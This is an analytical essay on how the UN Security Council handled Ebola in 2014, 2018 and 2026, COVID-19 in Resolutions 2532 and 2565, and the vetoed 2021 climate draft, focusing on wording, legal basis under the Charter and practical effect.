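Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, gave the Council the September figures and called them vast underestimates. David Nabarro, the UN's Ebola coordinator, told members that cases were doubling every three weeks and that the response needed to be 20 times larger. Jackson Niamah, who led a team at a Médecins Sans Frontières treatment centre in Monrovia, Liberia, said by video that staff were turning patients away for lack of beds and that people were dying at the front door. The best account of the meeting is the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), which also contains the full resolution.

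Ebola came before the Council through a peacekeeping mission, as AIDS partly had. The UN was planning to shrink its mission in Liberia, and Samantha Power, the American ambassador, took the occasion to propose an emergency meeting on the disease. On 15 September the Council kept the mission at its existing strength until the end of the year, as the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2176 (2014), Security Council Approves Three-Month Extension* (2014) reports. The Council adopted Resolution 2177 three days later.

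The Council adopted the Ebola resolution unanimously. Power announced 130 co-sponsors that day, while Scrip's *Ebola* and The Global Observatory give 134. Either figure was the highest for any resolution in the Council's history.

In the preamble, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was "a threat to international peace and security". Its reasons, given in the preceding paragraph, were that the three worst-hit countries could lose what they had gained from years of peacebuilding, that the outbreak was already undermining their stability, and that, unless contained, it might lead to more civil unrest and a worse political and security climate. Annan had described the same chain of causes for AIDS, from sickness to weak institutions to disorder, but this time the Council could point to instability that had already begun. Liberia and Sierra Leone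 had also recently been through civil wars, whereas the countries that Malawi's delegate had named in 2000 were at peace.

The Council based its finding on the extent of the outbreak, not on the virus itself. It had made no such finding for the smaller Ebola outbreaks that had occurred since 1976, and the wording gives no reason to think the next small one would qualify.

### What the Council asked for

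None of the resolution's thirteen operative paragraphs mentions Chapter VII. The word "decides" appears only in the last, where the Council "decides to remain seized of the matter", a standard formula for keeping a subject on its agenda.

The Council encouraged the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone to speed up diagnosis, isolation, treatment and public education, and to work together on their shared borders. It called on other states to provide field hospitals, laboratories, trained staff and aircraft, and to let aid through. It urged them to carry out WHO's temporary recommendations. It asked the Secretary-General to help all parts of the UN respond faster, and encouraged WHO to strengthen its technical leadership.

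The paragraph on travel came closest to an order because it identified particular conduct that had to change, rather than appealing generally for help. The Council called on states to lift "general travel and border restrictions" that were isolating the three countries, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving them. Opinio Juris' *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola*, a post from the day of the vote, describes this paragraph and the appeals for aid as "direct instructions to member states and private industry".

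That reading is generous, because "calls on" may or may not be binding in a Council text, and nothing else in this one suggests that the Council meant to bind anyone. The Charter binds airlines only through the governments that regulate them. WHO's recommendations were voluntary before the vote and remained so, because the Council only "urges" states to follow them.

Ten years earlier, according to Burci and Quirin, a panel of experts advising the Secretary-General had envisaged the Council working with WHO to enforce quarantines under Chapter VII. In 2014 the Council did nearly the opposite and asked governments to open their borders. Australia's delegate explained that blanket restrictions were making it harder to fly in medical staff and were cutting off trade.

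### The disputed legal basis

Lawyers disagree about how to classify Resolution 2177. For Burci and Quirin, its determination of a threat to the peace "points to Chapter VII", but the Council placed it in the preamble and took no enforcement action. The placement proves little, since Article 39 determinations often appear in preambles. The lack of enforcement matters more, because it leaves the finding with no obvious legal function.

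Ilja Richard Pavone's *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2016) treats the resolution as an Article 39 finding followed by recommendations under Article 40. The Article 40 part is less convincing, because provisional measures under that article are meant for the parties to a situation, and an epidemic has no parties. The Council also did not need Article 40, since Article 39 itself allows recommendations.

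According to Opinio Juris, the Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VI, "apparently due to concerns from Russia". The post gives no source for these concerns, and "apparently" suggests that its information was second-hand. In the UN's summary of the meeting, the Russian delegate expressed concern about the spread of the virus and listed Russian aid, including medical supplies to treat 60,000 people, but did not object to the finding. The evidence for Russian reluctance is therefore thin, but the post could still be right. Russia had refused even to discuss AIDS in the Council in January 2000, and a government that had obtained the wording it wanted in private would have had little reason to complain in public.

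Russian concerns might explain why the 2014 Ebola resolution does not invoke Chapter VII, but they do not make it a Chapter VI resolution. The Council used "determining", the verb of Article 39, and stated that the threat existed. It could instead have used Chapter VI's wording and called the outbreak "likely to endanger" international peace and security, as it did for COVID-19 six years later in resolution 2532.

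Pobjie's objection to the looser phrase "international peace and security" is harder to dismiss for Ebola than for Libya, Somalia or Haiti, because the Council did not impose sanctions or authorize force after the Ebola finding.

Several delegates also treated the finding as a political signal. Power described the resolution as a call to action. Others seemed keen to show that the Council was entitled to discuss a disease. France's delegate said, in the words of the UN's summary, that Ebola was a threat "particularly because" some affected countries were just emerging from conflict. Rwanda's delegate argued that the disease put fragile gains from peacekeeping at risk. Chile's went furthest, arguing that things other than armed conflict could threaten peace and that the Council was therefore bound to act.

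Resolution 2177 can be both a signal and a legal finding, since its wording is best read as an Article 39 determination that the Council used to attract attention and help. It is therefore fairly good evidence that a danger without an enemy can count as a threat to the peace. As Pavone notes, the Council had never before classed an entirely natural event as such a threat. But the resolution provides hardly any evidence that the Council would use its enforcement powers against a danger of this kind.

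One practical reason for this restraint, according to Burci and Quirin, is that enforcement "cannot be directed against particular 'targets'" in an epidemic. Although the Council could not act against the virus itself, it could have acted against governments that had closed borders and banned flights, which it believed was making the outbreak worse. It could have issued a binding decision requiring them to admit medical staff and supplies. Its members presumably preferred persuasion, and some may not have wanted to set a precedent for the Council overruling a state's border controls during an epidemic.

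### What changed after September 2014

The most visible result was the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER). Ban Ki-moon, by then Secretary-General, called it an emergency health mission, and it was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission. In letters dated 17 September, a day before the Council voted on resolution 2177, he told the Council and the General Assembly of the decision to create it. Resolution 2177 contains no mandate for UNMEER, but on 19 September the General Assembly adopted resolution 69/1, in which it asked Ban to take whatever measures were necessary to set up the mission promptly.

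UNMEER began deploying within days. Its head, Anthony Banbury, reported two months later at the UN Security Council's *7318th meeting* (2014). In its first 30 days the mission had tried to do the information-gathering, planning and deployment that would normally take a UN mission several months. It was working in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and was about to start in Mali. Much of its job was to coordinate other organisations in isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely. The response was reaching 55 per cent of its target for isolating patients and 87 per cent of its target for safe burials. Banbury warned that these figures overstated the progress because they covered only known cases.

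By then weekly new cases were falling or steady overall, although still rising quickly in some areas. The worst projections from September had not come true. UNMEER closed on 31 July 2015 and handed its coordinating role to WHO. In the two weeks before the UN Security Council's *7502nd meeting* (2015) that August, Guinea and Sierra Leone together had three cases a week.

Funding also arrived, but more slowly than the UN wanted. In September 2014 Ban estimated that almost $1 billion would be needed over the next few months. By late November the UN's share of the work was estimated to cost $1.5 billion up to March 2015, and the UN was still more than $600 million short. A UN trust fund had reached its first target of $100 million, and 40 governments eventually paid into it. A recovery conference in July 2015 raised more than $3.4 billion in new financing.

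It is difficult to say how much of this the Council caused, because so much was already under way:

- The African Union authorised a military and civilian medical mission on 19 August, and its first staff reached Liberia by the middle of September. The mission eventually sent more than 850 medical workers.
- On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Ban asking for a coordinated international response. The UN activated a crisis mechanism for Ebola a week later.
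- Barack Obama had announced the deployment of 3,000 American troops before the Council met, and Britain had announced a package of aid for Sierra Leone.
- Ghana had already allowed the UN to resume an air shuttle between Monrovia and Accra, and the Council thanked it for this in the resolution.

Banbury nonetheless told Council members that their attention had been "extremely important" in mobilising political will and resources. He had seen the response from the inside, but he was also speaking to the body whose support the mission needed. Nabarro and Chan, who were in charge of the response, gave the main credit to others. Nabarro credited communities that had abandoned old burial customs and changed how they cared for the sick, while Chan, speaking in 2015, credited leaders at the highest level of government.

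The Council probably sped up the response to the outbreak. A record number of governments co-sponsored the resolution, publicly calling the outbreak a grave danger, which made it awkward for them to send nothing. The five-hour meeting also gave many of them an occasion to announce aid. But the response was already growing, and nobody has a good way to measure the Council's effect separately.

The effect of the call to lift travel restrictions is easier to assess, because governments could either comply or refuse. Two months after the vote, Burci and Quirin described compliance with WHO's recommendations as "uneven", especially with the advice against general border closures and flight suspensions. Some travel links stayed open, and Ghana became a base for relief flights. But an unenforced request from the Council, even a unanimous one, seems to have had limited influence on governments whose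 voters were frightened of the disease.

### The securitisation debate

Resolution 2177 also revived an argument about securitisation, which means treating a social or technical problem as a security matter so that exceptional measures seem justified. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars including Barry Buzan. They argued that security should cover economic, social and environmental dangers as well as foreign armies. Critics of the resolution feared a "militarisation of health", in which soldiers and coercion would replace doctors and consent.

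Pavone replies that the Council authorised no force and sent no troops to police borders, control unrest or guard burials. It only made recommendations, which brought money and attention to the response. Pavone therefore considers the resolution less revolutionary than many scholars believed.

The reply is right about the Council but leaves out that soldiers were an important part of the response on the ground. The United States sent troops, the African Union's mission included military personnel, and Chan told the Council that several governments were using military assets. But these soldiers handled logistics and built treatment centres, and they came after the affected governments had asked for help, not under a Chapter VII mandate. The Council also resisted sealing off the affected countries, the most obvious security reaction to an epidemic, and on that point it did almost the reverse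 of what the critics feared.

A second worry is that the Council treats a disease this way only when it frightens powerful states. Pavone traces the link between health and security partly to rich countries' discovery that epidemics from poorer ones could reach them, and to the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The history of the two resolutions gives this worry some support. France's delegate told the Council in July 2000 that AIDS had killed ten times as many people in Africa the year before as all the continent's wars. Yet the Council said only that AIDS "may pose a risk", while it called Ebola, with about 2,500 known deaths, a threat to international peace and security. There were defensible reasons for the difference. Ebola cases were doubling every three weeks in countries whose governments were close to being overwhelmed, while AIDS was spreading slowly and mostly had not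 destabilised the states it hit. But a standard based on speed and disruption will tend to exclude dangers that kill many people over a longer period.

Burci and Quirin thought the two resolutions of September 2014 were a proportionate response that divided the work sensibly, with the UN handling security and coordination and WHO keeping the technical side. Supporters of WHO might also object that the Council was taking over its work, but Burci and Quirin both worked for WHO and had reason to notice if that had happened.

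### Ebola in eastern Congo, 2018 and 2026

In 2018 Ebola was spreading in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where UN peacekeepers had been dealing with armed groups for years. This time the Council could direct its demands at the parties to a conflict. Security Council Report's *International Peace and Security, and Pandemics*, a 2020 comparison of the health resolutions, quotes resolution 2439, in which the Council expressed serious concern that insecurity was "severely hampering the response efforts" and helping the virus to spread. The Council condemned attacks by armed groups, called for an immediate end to hostilities, and demanded that all parties give medical staff "full, safe, immediate and unhindered access".

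"Demands", the verb in resolution 2439, is stronger than any the Council had used with states in 2014. The resolution's concern was that conflict made Ebola harder to control, whereas resolution 2177 had treated the disease as a danger to peace. The passages that Security Council Report quotes contain no determination that the 2018 outbreak was itself a threat to the peace. The Council had less need for one, because the conflict was already on its agenda and the people obstructing the response were fighters whom it could tell to stop.

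A much larger epidemic began in the same country in mid-May 2026. The virus is Bundibugyo, a species of Ebola with no vaccine or specific treatment (United Nations, *Spotlight on the Ebola Outbreak*). WHO again declared an international emergency. Xinhua's *UN chief regrets lack of int'l attention to Ebola, calls for action* (2026) gives 5,713 confirmed cases and 2,744 deaths by 25 August, slightly more than the toll when the Council adopted resolution 2177. By 17 November, the epidemic had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces, according to the WHO Director-General (2026).

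The Council has discussed the epidemic, but mostly as part of wider problems. Britain's deputy ambassador raised it in a meeting on Central Africa (Young, *The UK is deeply concerned about the Ebola outbreak in eastern DRC*). When the Council met on the Congo at the end of September, Ebola was expected to come up alongside a failing ceasefire with M23 rebels and rising tension with Rwanda, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Council appears not to have repeated its 2014 finding for this epidemic or any other outbreak.

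The wording of that finding may be part of the reason. Members had relied on an "unprecedented extent", and the 2026 epidemic is only the second largest on record, as Madad (2026) notes in *Pandemic Promises Meet the Second-Largest Ebola Outbreak on Record*. But Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in August that it was the fastest-growing Ebola epidemic ever recorded, so supporters of a new finding could still call it unprecedented. A better explanation is probably that eastern Congo is already on the Council's agenda, so members can discuss the epidemic without a new finding.

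In 2014, though, the finding served mainly to attract help, which the 2026 response has badly needed. In late August the response had 48 per cent of the $2.13 billion the UN had asked for. Guterres complained that political attention was lagging behind events and spoke of a "virus of indifference".

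## COVID-19 and the weaker wording of Resolution 2532

COVID-19 spread much further than Ebola had in 2014, yet the Security Council responded more slowly and described the disease in weaker terms. The Council adopted its Ebola resolution 41 days after WHO declared an international emergency, but took 153 days to adopt one on COVID-19. In resolution 2532 of 1 July 2020, it called the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security but did not call it a threat. The Council also used the resolution to demand, for the first time, a general ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda, but very few combatants heeded it.

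### A hundred days of negotiation

Some members doubted from the start that the Council should address the pandemic. When Estonia proposed a press statement on 18 March, China and South Africa questioned the link with international peace and security and asked whether the Council should be commenting on matters such as the global economy (Security Council Report, *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19*, 2020).

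On 23 March, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones, which gave Council members a more suitable subject. According to International Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars, the UN estimated that warring parties in eleven countries had acknowledged the appeal by early April.

By then the Council's members were working on two drafts. France was negotiating one with the other permanent members, but the talks soon stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus to China. Tunisia wrote the other with the rest of the ten elected members, who argued about sanctions. Guterres had suggested waiving any sanctions that hindered the response to the pandemic, and South Africa wanted the Council to support the idea. European members expected the United States to refuse, and worried about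 what such wording would mean for the EU's own sanctions.

France eventually persuaded the American and Chinese governments to accept the name COVID-19. But on 14 April President Donald Trump suspended American funding for WHO, pending a review of how it had handled the pandemic, and from then on the United States opposed any mention of the agency, while China insisted on one. Precedent supported China's position, since the Council had mentioned WHO in its earlier health resolutions, and Russia and five of the elected members also wanted the reference.

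France and Tunisia merged their drafts and presented the result on 23 April. They then lengthened the proposed pause in fighting from 30 to 90 days, because some members thought a month was too short for delivering aid. The United States offered to drop all its other proposed changes, including a call for "transparency" apparently aimed at China, but it would not accept a text that named WHO. On 7 May the sponsors tried the vaguer phrase "specialized health agencies", which they believed the Americans would accept. They put the draft under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline.

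The next day the United States objected. One of its diplomats complained that China had "repeatedly blocked compromises", DW reported. A State Department official, quoted by Daily Sabah, wanted either a resolution limited to the ceasefire or a broader one that dealt with "transparency and accountability". With the talks apparently deadlocked, Estonia and Germany then suggested a shorter resolution centred on the ceasefire, but it gained little support.

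In June the sponsors found a solution, which was for the Council to state that it had "considered" General Assembly resolution 74/270, in which the Assembly had acknowledged WHO's crucial role. Resolution 2532 therefore does not itself mention WHO. Russia objected late because the sponsors, at American request, had changed "welcoming" Guterres's proposals to "recognizing" them, which weakened the implied support for sanctions waivers. But it did not propose an amendment, and all fifteen members voted in favour on 1 July, 100 days after the appeal.

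### From "constitutes a threat" to "likely to endanger"

The drafters almost certainly consulted the 2014 Ebola resolution, because they reused its phrase "unprecedented extent", but they changed most of the surrounding wording.

| | Resolution 2177 (Ebola, 2014) | Resolution 2532 (COVID-19, 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Determining" | "Considering" |
| Subject | "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak in Africa | "unprecedented extent" of the pandemic |
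| Finding | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" |
| WHO | Central role recognised | Not named |
| Strongest wording addressed to states | "Calls on" them to lift travel restrictions | "Demands" a ceasefire |

The new phrase comes from Article 33, the first article of Chapter VI. It describes something that could become a threat to the peace, and it does not trigger the Council's Chapter VII powers. The Council could not use that phrase alone to impose sanctions or authorise force against a government that kept fighting. It would first have needed an Article 39 determination, either a new one about the pandemic or an existing one about the country concerned.

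How far the Council retreated depends on how one reads the Ebola resolution. Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, sees a clear step down from a threat to something that had not yet reached the threshold of Article 39. Pobjie thinks that a "threat to international peace and security" and a situation "likely to endanger" it mean the same thing under the Charter, and that both fall short of a threat to the peace. On that reading, the change of words had almost no legal effect. On either reading, little was lost in practice at first, because the Council had not used its enforcement powers against Ebola.

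It is unclear who asked for the softer phrase. Security Council Report describes the talks in detail but mentions no argument about it. Pobjie suggests that governments generally object less to saying that something is likely to endanger peace than to calling it a threat to the peace, because the weaker wording does not lead to coercion. This seems likely to be true here too.

The Council also gave narrower reasons than it had for Ebola in 2014. Villarreal distinguishes diseases that destabilise countries by themselves from diseases that matter to the Council because they spread in places already at war. Ebola in West Africa belonged to the first group. Resolution 2532 focused on countries at war, recovering from war or in humanitarian crisis, which puts COVID-19 mostly in the second group.

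Members could have made a broader case. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 August 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020) records a debate that month in which Guterres warned that the pandemic was eroding trust in governments and that at least 23 countries had postponed national elections or referendums. Sarah Cliffe of New York University expected the world economy to shrink by 5 to 6 per cent, and said research linked a fall of about that size to a roughly 50 per cent higher risk of conflict. These were forecasts, like those about AIDS in 2000, but they applied to nearly every country at once.

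### What the Council demanded

In the first of Resolution 2532's eight operative paragraphs, the Council "demands a general and immediate cessation of hostilities in all situations on its agenda". In the second, it "calls upon all parties to armed conflicts" to begin a humanitarian pause of at least 90 consecutive days to allow aid deliveries and medical evacuations. The demand therefore covers only conflicts already on the Council's agenda, while the weaker request covers every armed conflict.

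The third paragraph exempts military operations against Islamic State, al-Qaida, the al-Nusra Front and other terrorist groups that the Council has listed. Britain, Russia and the United States had made clear that they would not support a text that restricted their counter-terrorism operations. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the exemption would allow fighting to continue in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Governments in those wars often described their enemies as terrorists, so the exemption also gave them an excuse to keep fighting.

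The remaining paragraphs of the resolution are mostly about the UN itself. The Council asked Guterres to speed up the UN's response to the pandemic, report on that response, and have peacekeepers support host governments within the missions' existing mandates. Because the reports were to cover the UN's own work, Guterres would have had to interpret his instructions broadly to name the worst violators of the ceasefire, as USIP hoped the reports would. The Council did not threaten any measures against parties that ignored the ceasefire.

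### Who stopped fighting

International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020), published a month after the vote, found that the resolution's practical effects had been "all but nil". Only one warring party, the Colombian guerrilla group National Liberation Army (ELN), had cited the resolution when offering to suspend hostilities, and the Colombian government rejected the offer.

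Wider counts are not much more encouraging, though they reflect reactions to Guterres's appeal as much as to the resolution. *Call Unanswered* (2020), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, looked at 43 countries in May, before the Council had acted. In 31 of them the warring parties had taken no steps to meet the appeal, and many had increased their violence. Most of the positive responses elsewhere were only statements of support. A later report published by CNXUS (2021) counted 25 ceasefires declared in 17 countries since March 2020. Only six involved more than one side, and many of the 25 covered a limited area or a short period.

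Villarreal points to two agreements that followed the resolution, in Libya and in Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed between Armenia and Azerbaijan, but neither is good evidence of compliance. The war in Nagorno-Karabakh began on 27 September 2020, when a 90-day pause starting with the vote would still have been in force. In the first weeks of the pandemic, both sides in Libya welcomed the idea of a pause, but fighting resumed at once, and they did not agree on a ceasefire until October. The resolution may have helped the mediators in Libya a little.

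The Council's delay probably wasted only a small chance of keeping truces alive. Ban Ki-moon, the former Secretary-General, told members in August that "valuable months were wasted in arguments over the details of the text". USIP also thought that timely action might have made a difference, because the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen and the ELN both returned to fighting while diplomats argued. But the ELN's truce lasted only a month, so the Council would have had to act in April, before it ended, and International Crisis Group saw strong reasons to doubt that even a quick resolution would have sustained such truces.

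### Whether the ceasefire was binding

Pavone argues that the resolution is a recommendation under Article 36(1), so governments had no legal duty to obey it. That article, in Chapter VI, lets the Council recommend ways of settling a dispute or a similar situation. The resolution's wording about endangering peace is good evidence for Pavone's reading. Pavone also relies on the verbs "demands" and "calls upon", but these are not good evidence because either can introduce a binding paragraph. Article 36 is also an awkward basis for a ceasefire in dozens of unrelated wars, because it concerns procedures for settling a particular conflict.

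Pobjie accepts that Article 36 is a possible basis but proposes another, the Council's "primary responsibility" under Article 24(1). Article 24(2) lists the chapters that contain the Council's "specific powers". Pobjie reasons that specific powers imply a general one, and that the list is clearly incomplete, as even Kelsen acknowledged. The International Court of Justice also held, in an opinion on compensation for injured UN staff, that the UN has whatever unwritten powers are essential to its duties.

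The Council may therefore act on anything that endangers international peace and security, which covers more than threats to the peace. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Council's "decisions" and does not limit these to decisions under Chapter VII. If both points are right, the Council can give a binding order without an Article 39 determination, as long as it does not use sanctions or force.

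The strongest authority for this argument is the Court's 1971 Namibia opinion. South Africa had governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate, which the General Assembly terminated in 1966. In resolution 276 of 1970, the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and called upon all states to avoid dealings with its government that were inconsistent with that declaration. Although the Council did not invoke Chapter VII, the Court advised that the resolution bound all UN members. It found the authority for the resolution in Article 24, where the mention of specific powers "does not exclude the existence of implied powers".

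The Court clearly accepted the general principle, but the facts in Namibia were very different from those of COVID-19. The UN had special responsibility for the territory, and the government occupying it had lost its legal right to be there. States arguably already had a duty not to recognise an illegal occupation, and nobody was required to stop fighting a war. The opinion therefore supports the existence of a general power much better than it supports using that power to order ceasefires around the world.

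The opinion also contains the Court's test for whether a particular resolution binds, which gives mixed results for resolution 2532:

- **Terms:** "demands" suggests an obligation, while "likely to endanger" suggests Chapter VI.
- **Discussions:** the insistence on a counter-terrorism exemption is a point in favour of binding force, since governments have less need of exceptions to a text they may ignore. They may only have wanted to avoid embarrassment, though. Christoph Heusgen, the German ambassador, called the adoption "a very strong signal", according to the United Nations, which sounds more like politics than law.
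- **Articles invoked:** the Council named none, although it recalled its "primary responsibility", the phrase in Article 24(1).
- **Circumstances:** the Council attached no consequences to disobedience and, as Villarreal notes, it remained unclear after the 90 days what the consequences ought to have been.

Resolution 2532 was probably not binding. Pobjie claims only that binding force is "possible though unclear", which is fair for the demand in the resolution's first paragraph but overstates the case for the request in the second.

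The wider theory also faces objections. Kelsen considered another reading of Article 24(1), on which it only stresses the Council's political importance and creates no powers. France and Britain took a similar position after the Namibia opinion, insisting that binding decisions require an Article 39 determination. If they don't, it is hard to see why the drafters made that determination a condition for using Chapter VII. Pobjie answers that it controls when the Council can use coercion, which states had most reason to fear. This is reasonable, but an order to stop fighting is already a serious intrusion, and Article 40 places such provisional measures within Chapter VII.

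Nigel White, whom Pobjie cites, goes further, arguing that many supposed Chapter VII resolutions rest on Article 24, including the one that created the Yugoslavia tribunal. That example is difficult for his argument because the Council expressly invoked Chapter VII and the tribunal's appeals judges based its creation on Article 41.

A more practical problem is that Article 2(7) exempts only Chapter VII enforcement measures from the rule on domestic jurisdiction. A government that received an order under Article 24(1) about something on its own territory, such as a virus laboratory or an AI project, could therefore argue that the matter was domestic, though it might lose that argument if the danger crossed borders. If the government refused to comply, the Council would still need to make an Article 39 determination before it could impose sanctions.

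For some of the wars on its agenda, the Council did not need to rely on Article 24(1). In 2018, for example, it had determined that the situation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was a continuing threat to international peace and security in the region, and it could have based a binding ceasefire order there on that finding. In resolution 2532, however, it mentioned no such findings and treated all the conflicts alike.

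### Resolution 2565 and vaccines

The Council agreed on its second resolution on the pandemic much more easily. Dominic Raab, the British foreign secretary, announced the plan on 17 February 2021, and members unanimously adopted resolution 2565 nine days later. Security Council Report (2021) describes the negotiations as smooth, although China repeatedly asked for more time. The main cause of the previous year's delay had gone, because Joe Biden had replaced Trump in January and had promised to reverse the American withdrawal from WHO.

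In resolution 2565, the Council called for closer international cooperation on fair and affordable access to vaccines in places affected by conflict. It also repeated its demand for a ceasefire and sought a sustained humanitarian pause so that vaccination teams could work. Cliffe had warned members six months earlier that rich countries were outbidding one another in advance orders for vaccines. The Council did not order any government to give up doses or any company to produce more.

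There is little sign that the vaccine resolution achieved much. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, had delivered its first doses to Ghana two days before the vote, so later deliveries are weak evidence of the Council's influence. The second appeal for a pause in fighting did not do noticeably better than the first. In the final update of its ceasefire tracker in March 2022, PeaceRep concluded that early responses to Guterres's appeal had quickly given way to "business as usual". The resolution may have helped aid workers negotiate access in particular places, but this would be hard to detect in such a broad review.

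### Two permanent members blaming each other

Diplomats said in May 2020 that all fifteen members agreed on the ceasefire, according to NBC New York, but the United States and China were arguing about responsibility. Naming the virus after a place or mentioning transparency would have implied that China was at fault, and praising WHO would have embarrassed the United States, which had abandoned it. One diplomat called the whole process "trivial", and International Crisis Group reports that no member considered the ceasefire an overwhelming priority, so neither government had a strong reason to give way.

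Neither government had to cast a veto. Some members wanted to force a vote in early May to find out whether either would, but France and Tunisia declined. Pavone argues that they could safely have insisted on mentioning WHO because the veto applies only to decisions, not to recommendations. This is doubtful, because Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from "decisions under Chapter VI", so the Charter treats Chapter VI votes as decisions. The article did not require either government to abstain, since the Council was handling the pandemic as a general situation and not as a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

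Members reached agreement by removing whatever either government could read as an accusation. The remaining text was addressed mainly to the parties to wars in poorer countries, and it exempted the permanent members' own counter-terrorism operations. The Council did not ask where the virus had come from or how governments had handled the first reports of it. Article 34 allows it to investigate situations that might cause international friction, but China could have vetoed a proposal to investigate the pandemic's origins.

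The disease itself did not make this outcome inevitable. In 2014 the United States and China worked together against Ebola, and the Council could support a response that Washington was already leading. In 2020 the Council had no such effort to support. International Crisis Group also points out that the UN had peacekeepers in Liberia when Ebola struck, but little or no presence in places that COVID-19 hit early, such as Iran and Italy. Even a united Council would have had trouble finding a useful role there.

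## Climate change and the vetoed draft of 2021

On 13 December 2021 Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on climate change that would have imposed no legal duty on any state. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, a total exceeded only by the 2014 Ebola resolution. Members had reached agreement on COVID-19 by deleting whatever the United States or China disliked. Deleting text was of little use for climate change, because some critics objected to what the sponsors had left out.

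### From the first debate to the German draft

The Council first debated climate change in April 2007, at a meeting on energy, climate and security under a British presidency. According to Climate Diplomacy, the General Assembly adopted a resolution in June 2009, proposed by twelve Pacific island states, that asked the Secretary-General for a comprehensive report. The report, published that September, noted that many people saw climate change as making existing threats worse.

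Germany led a second debate in July 2011, and the Council issued a presidential statement. Members expressed concern that "possible" adverse effects of climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate" existing threats to peace (quoted by ReliefWeb). This falls far short of an Article 39 determination, because the effects are only possible and might only aggravate other threats. According to Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the statement was still the Council's only thematic text on climate change.

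The Council went further when it dealt with particular places. In resolution 2349 of March 2017, on the Lake Chad Basin, where Boko Haram insurgents were fighting several armies, it recognised climate change as one of the factors affecting the region's stability. It has also referred to climate risks in resolutions on Somalia, Darfur, Mali, and West Africa and the Sahel, according to IIEA's *Climate and Security at the UN Security Council*. Most of these places were already on the agenda because of armed conflict, so members could mention drought without agreeing that climate change in general was a matter for the Council.

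Germany tried to get that general agreement in 2020, when it was an elected member. It drafted a thematic resolution with nine other Council members, so the draft had ten backers and needed nine votes. But China, Russia and the United States, then under President Donald Trump, resisted strongly, and the draft never reached a vote (Security Council Report, *Climate Change and Security*, 2021). Germany did start an informal expert group on climate and security, which Council members join voluntarily.

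### What the 2021 draft contained

Ireland and Niger took over the subject in 2021 and based their text on the German one, though SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the new version as more narrowly focused on operations that the Council had mandated. The United States, by then under President Joe Biden, supported a resolution.

At the negotiating session on 11 October, twelve members wanted only minor changes. China, India and Russia questioned whether the Council should take up the subject, and Russia refused to discuss the text any further. When the sponsors put the draft under a silence procedure on 29 November, all three objected in nearly identical letters. The sponsors then removed a passage inviting the Secretary-General to consider appointing a climate security envoy. International Crisis Group reports that some supporters of the draft also had doubts about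 the envoy, because several UN envoys already dealt with climate change.

The final text (UN Security Council, 2021, S/2021/990) has a long preamble and seventeen operative paragraphs. According to the central passage of the preamble, effects such as drought, floods and rising seas can lead to water scarcity, hunger and displacement, "potentially leading to social tension" and "posing a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". The sponsors avoided both "threat" and the endangerment wording that the Council had used for COVID-19, and instead used "risk", as in the AIDS resolution of 2000. "Key risk" is a little stronger than that resolution's "may pose a risk".

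Another passage concerns small island states, whose loss of territory to the sea "may have implications for international peace and security". The preamble also acknowledges that the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which nearly all governments negotiate on climate, and the 2015 Paris Agreement are the primary forums for the global response.

| Paragraph | What the Council would have done |
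|---|---|
| 1 | Expressed its intention to take climate information into account when analysing and managing conflicts |
| 2 | Requested the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies |
| 3 | Requested a report within 24 months on the security effects of climate change in places on the Council's agenda, with recommendations |
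| 4 | Invited the Secretary-General to consider climate in planning missions, and requested better data and reporting |
| 5 | Encouraged governments and scientists to work together and make climate data available online |
| 6 | Encouraged the Secretary-General to provide mediation support with climate risks in mind |
| 7 | Encouraged UN missions and country teams to consider climate "within their existing mandates" |
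| 8 | Requested suitable training for peacekeeping staff "within existing resources", and urged states and other organisations to offer training too |
| 9 | Recognised the value of local expertise in research on climate risks |
| 10 | Recognised the importance of working with host countries on risk assessments |
| 11 | Welcomed the climate security staff in the UN's mission in Somalia and encouraged similar posts elsewhere |
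| 12 | Recognised the role of civil society, young people, women and others in peacebuilding |
| 13 | Requested UN missions to manage their own environmental impact |
| 14 | Welcomed the informal expert group |
| 15 | Encouraged governments and organisations to consider the security effects of climate change "as appropriate" |
| 16 | Encouraged the Peacebuilding Commission, a UN advisory body, to take up the subject |
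| 17 | Decided to keep the matter on its agenda |

Most of these paragraphs are about the UN's own staff. The strongest verb addressed to states is "urges", in the paragraph on training, and "decides" appears only in the usual closing formula. The draft contains no emission targets, sanctions or authorisation of force. It mentions cutting emissions only in the preamble, which acknowledges that early action helps to prevent conflict.

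News reports often made the draft sound stronger than it was. Peltz (2021) described it as "casting climate change as a threat to international peace and security" in the Associated Press report *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*. The rest of the report summarises the draft accurately, but this phrase is close to the Council's finding on Ebola, and the sponsors had not proposed such a finding for climate change.

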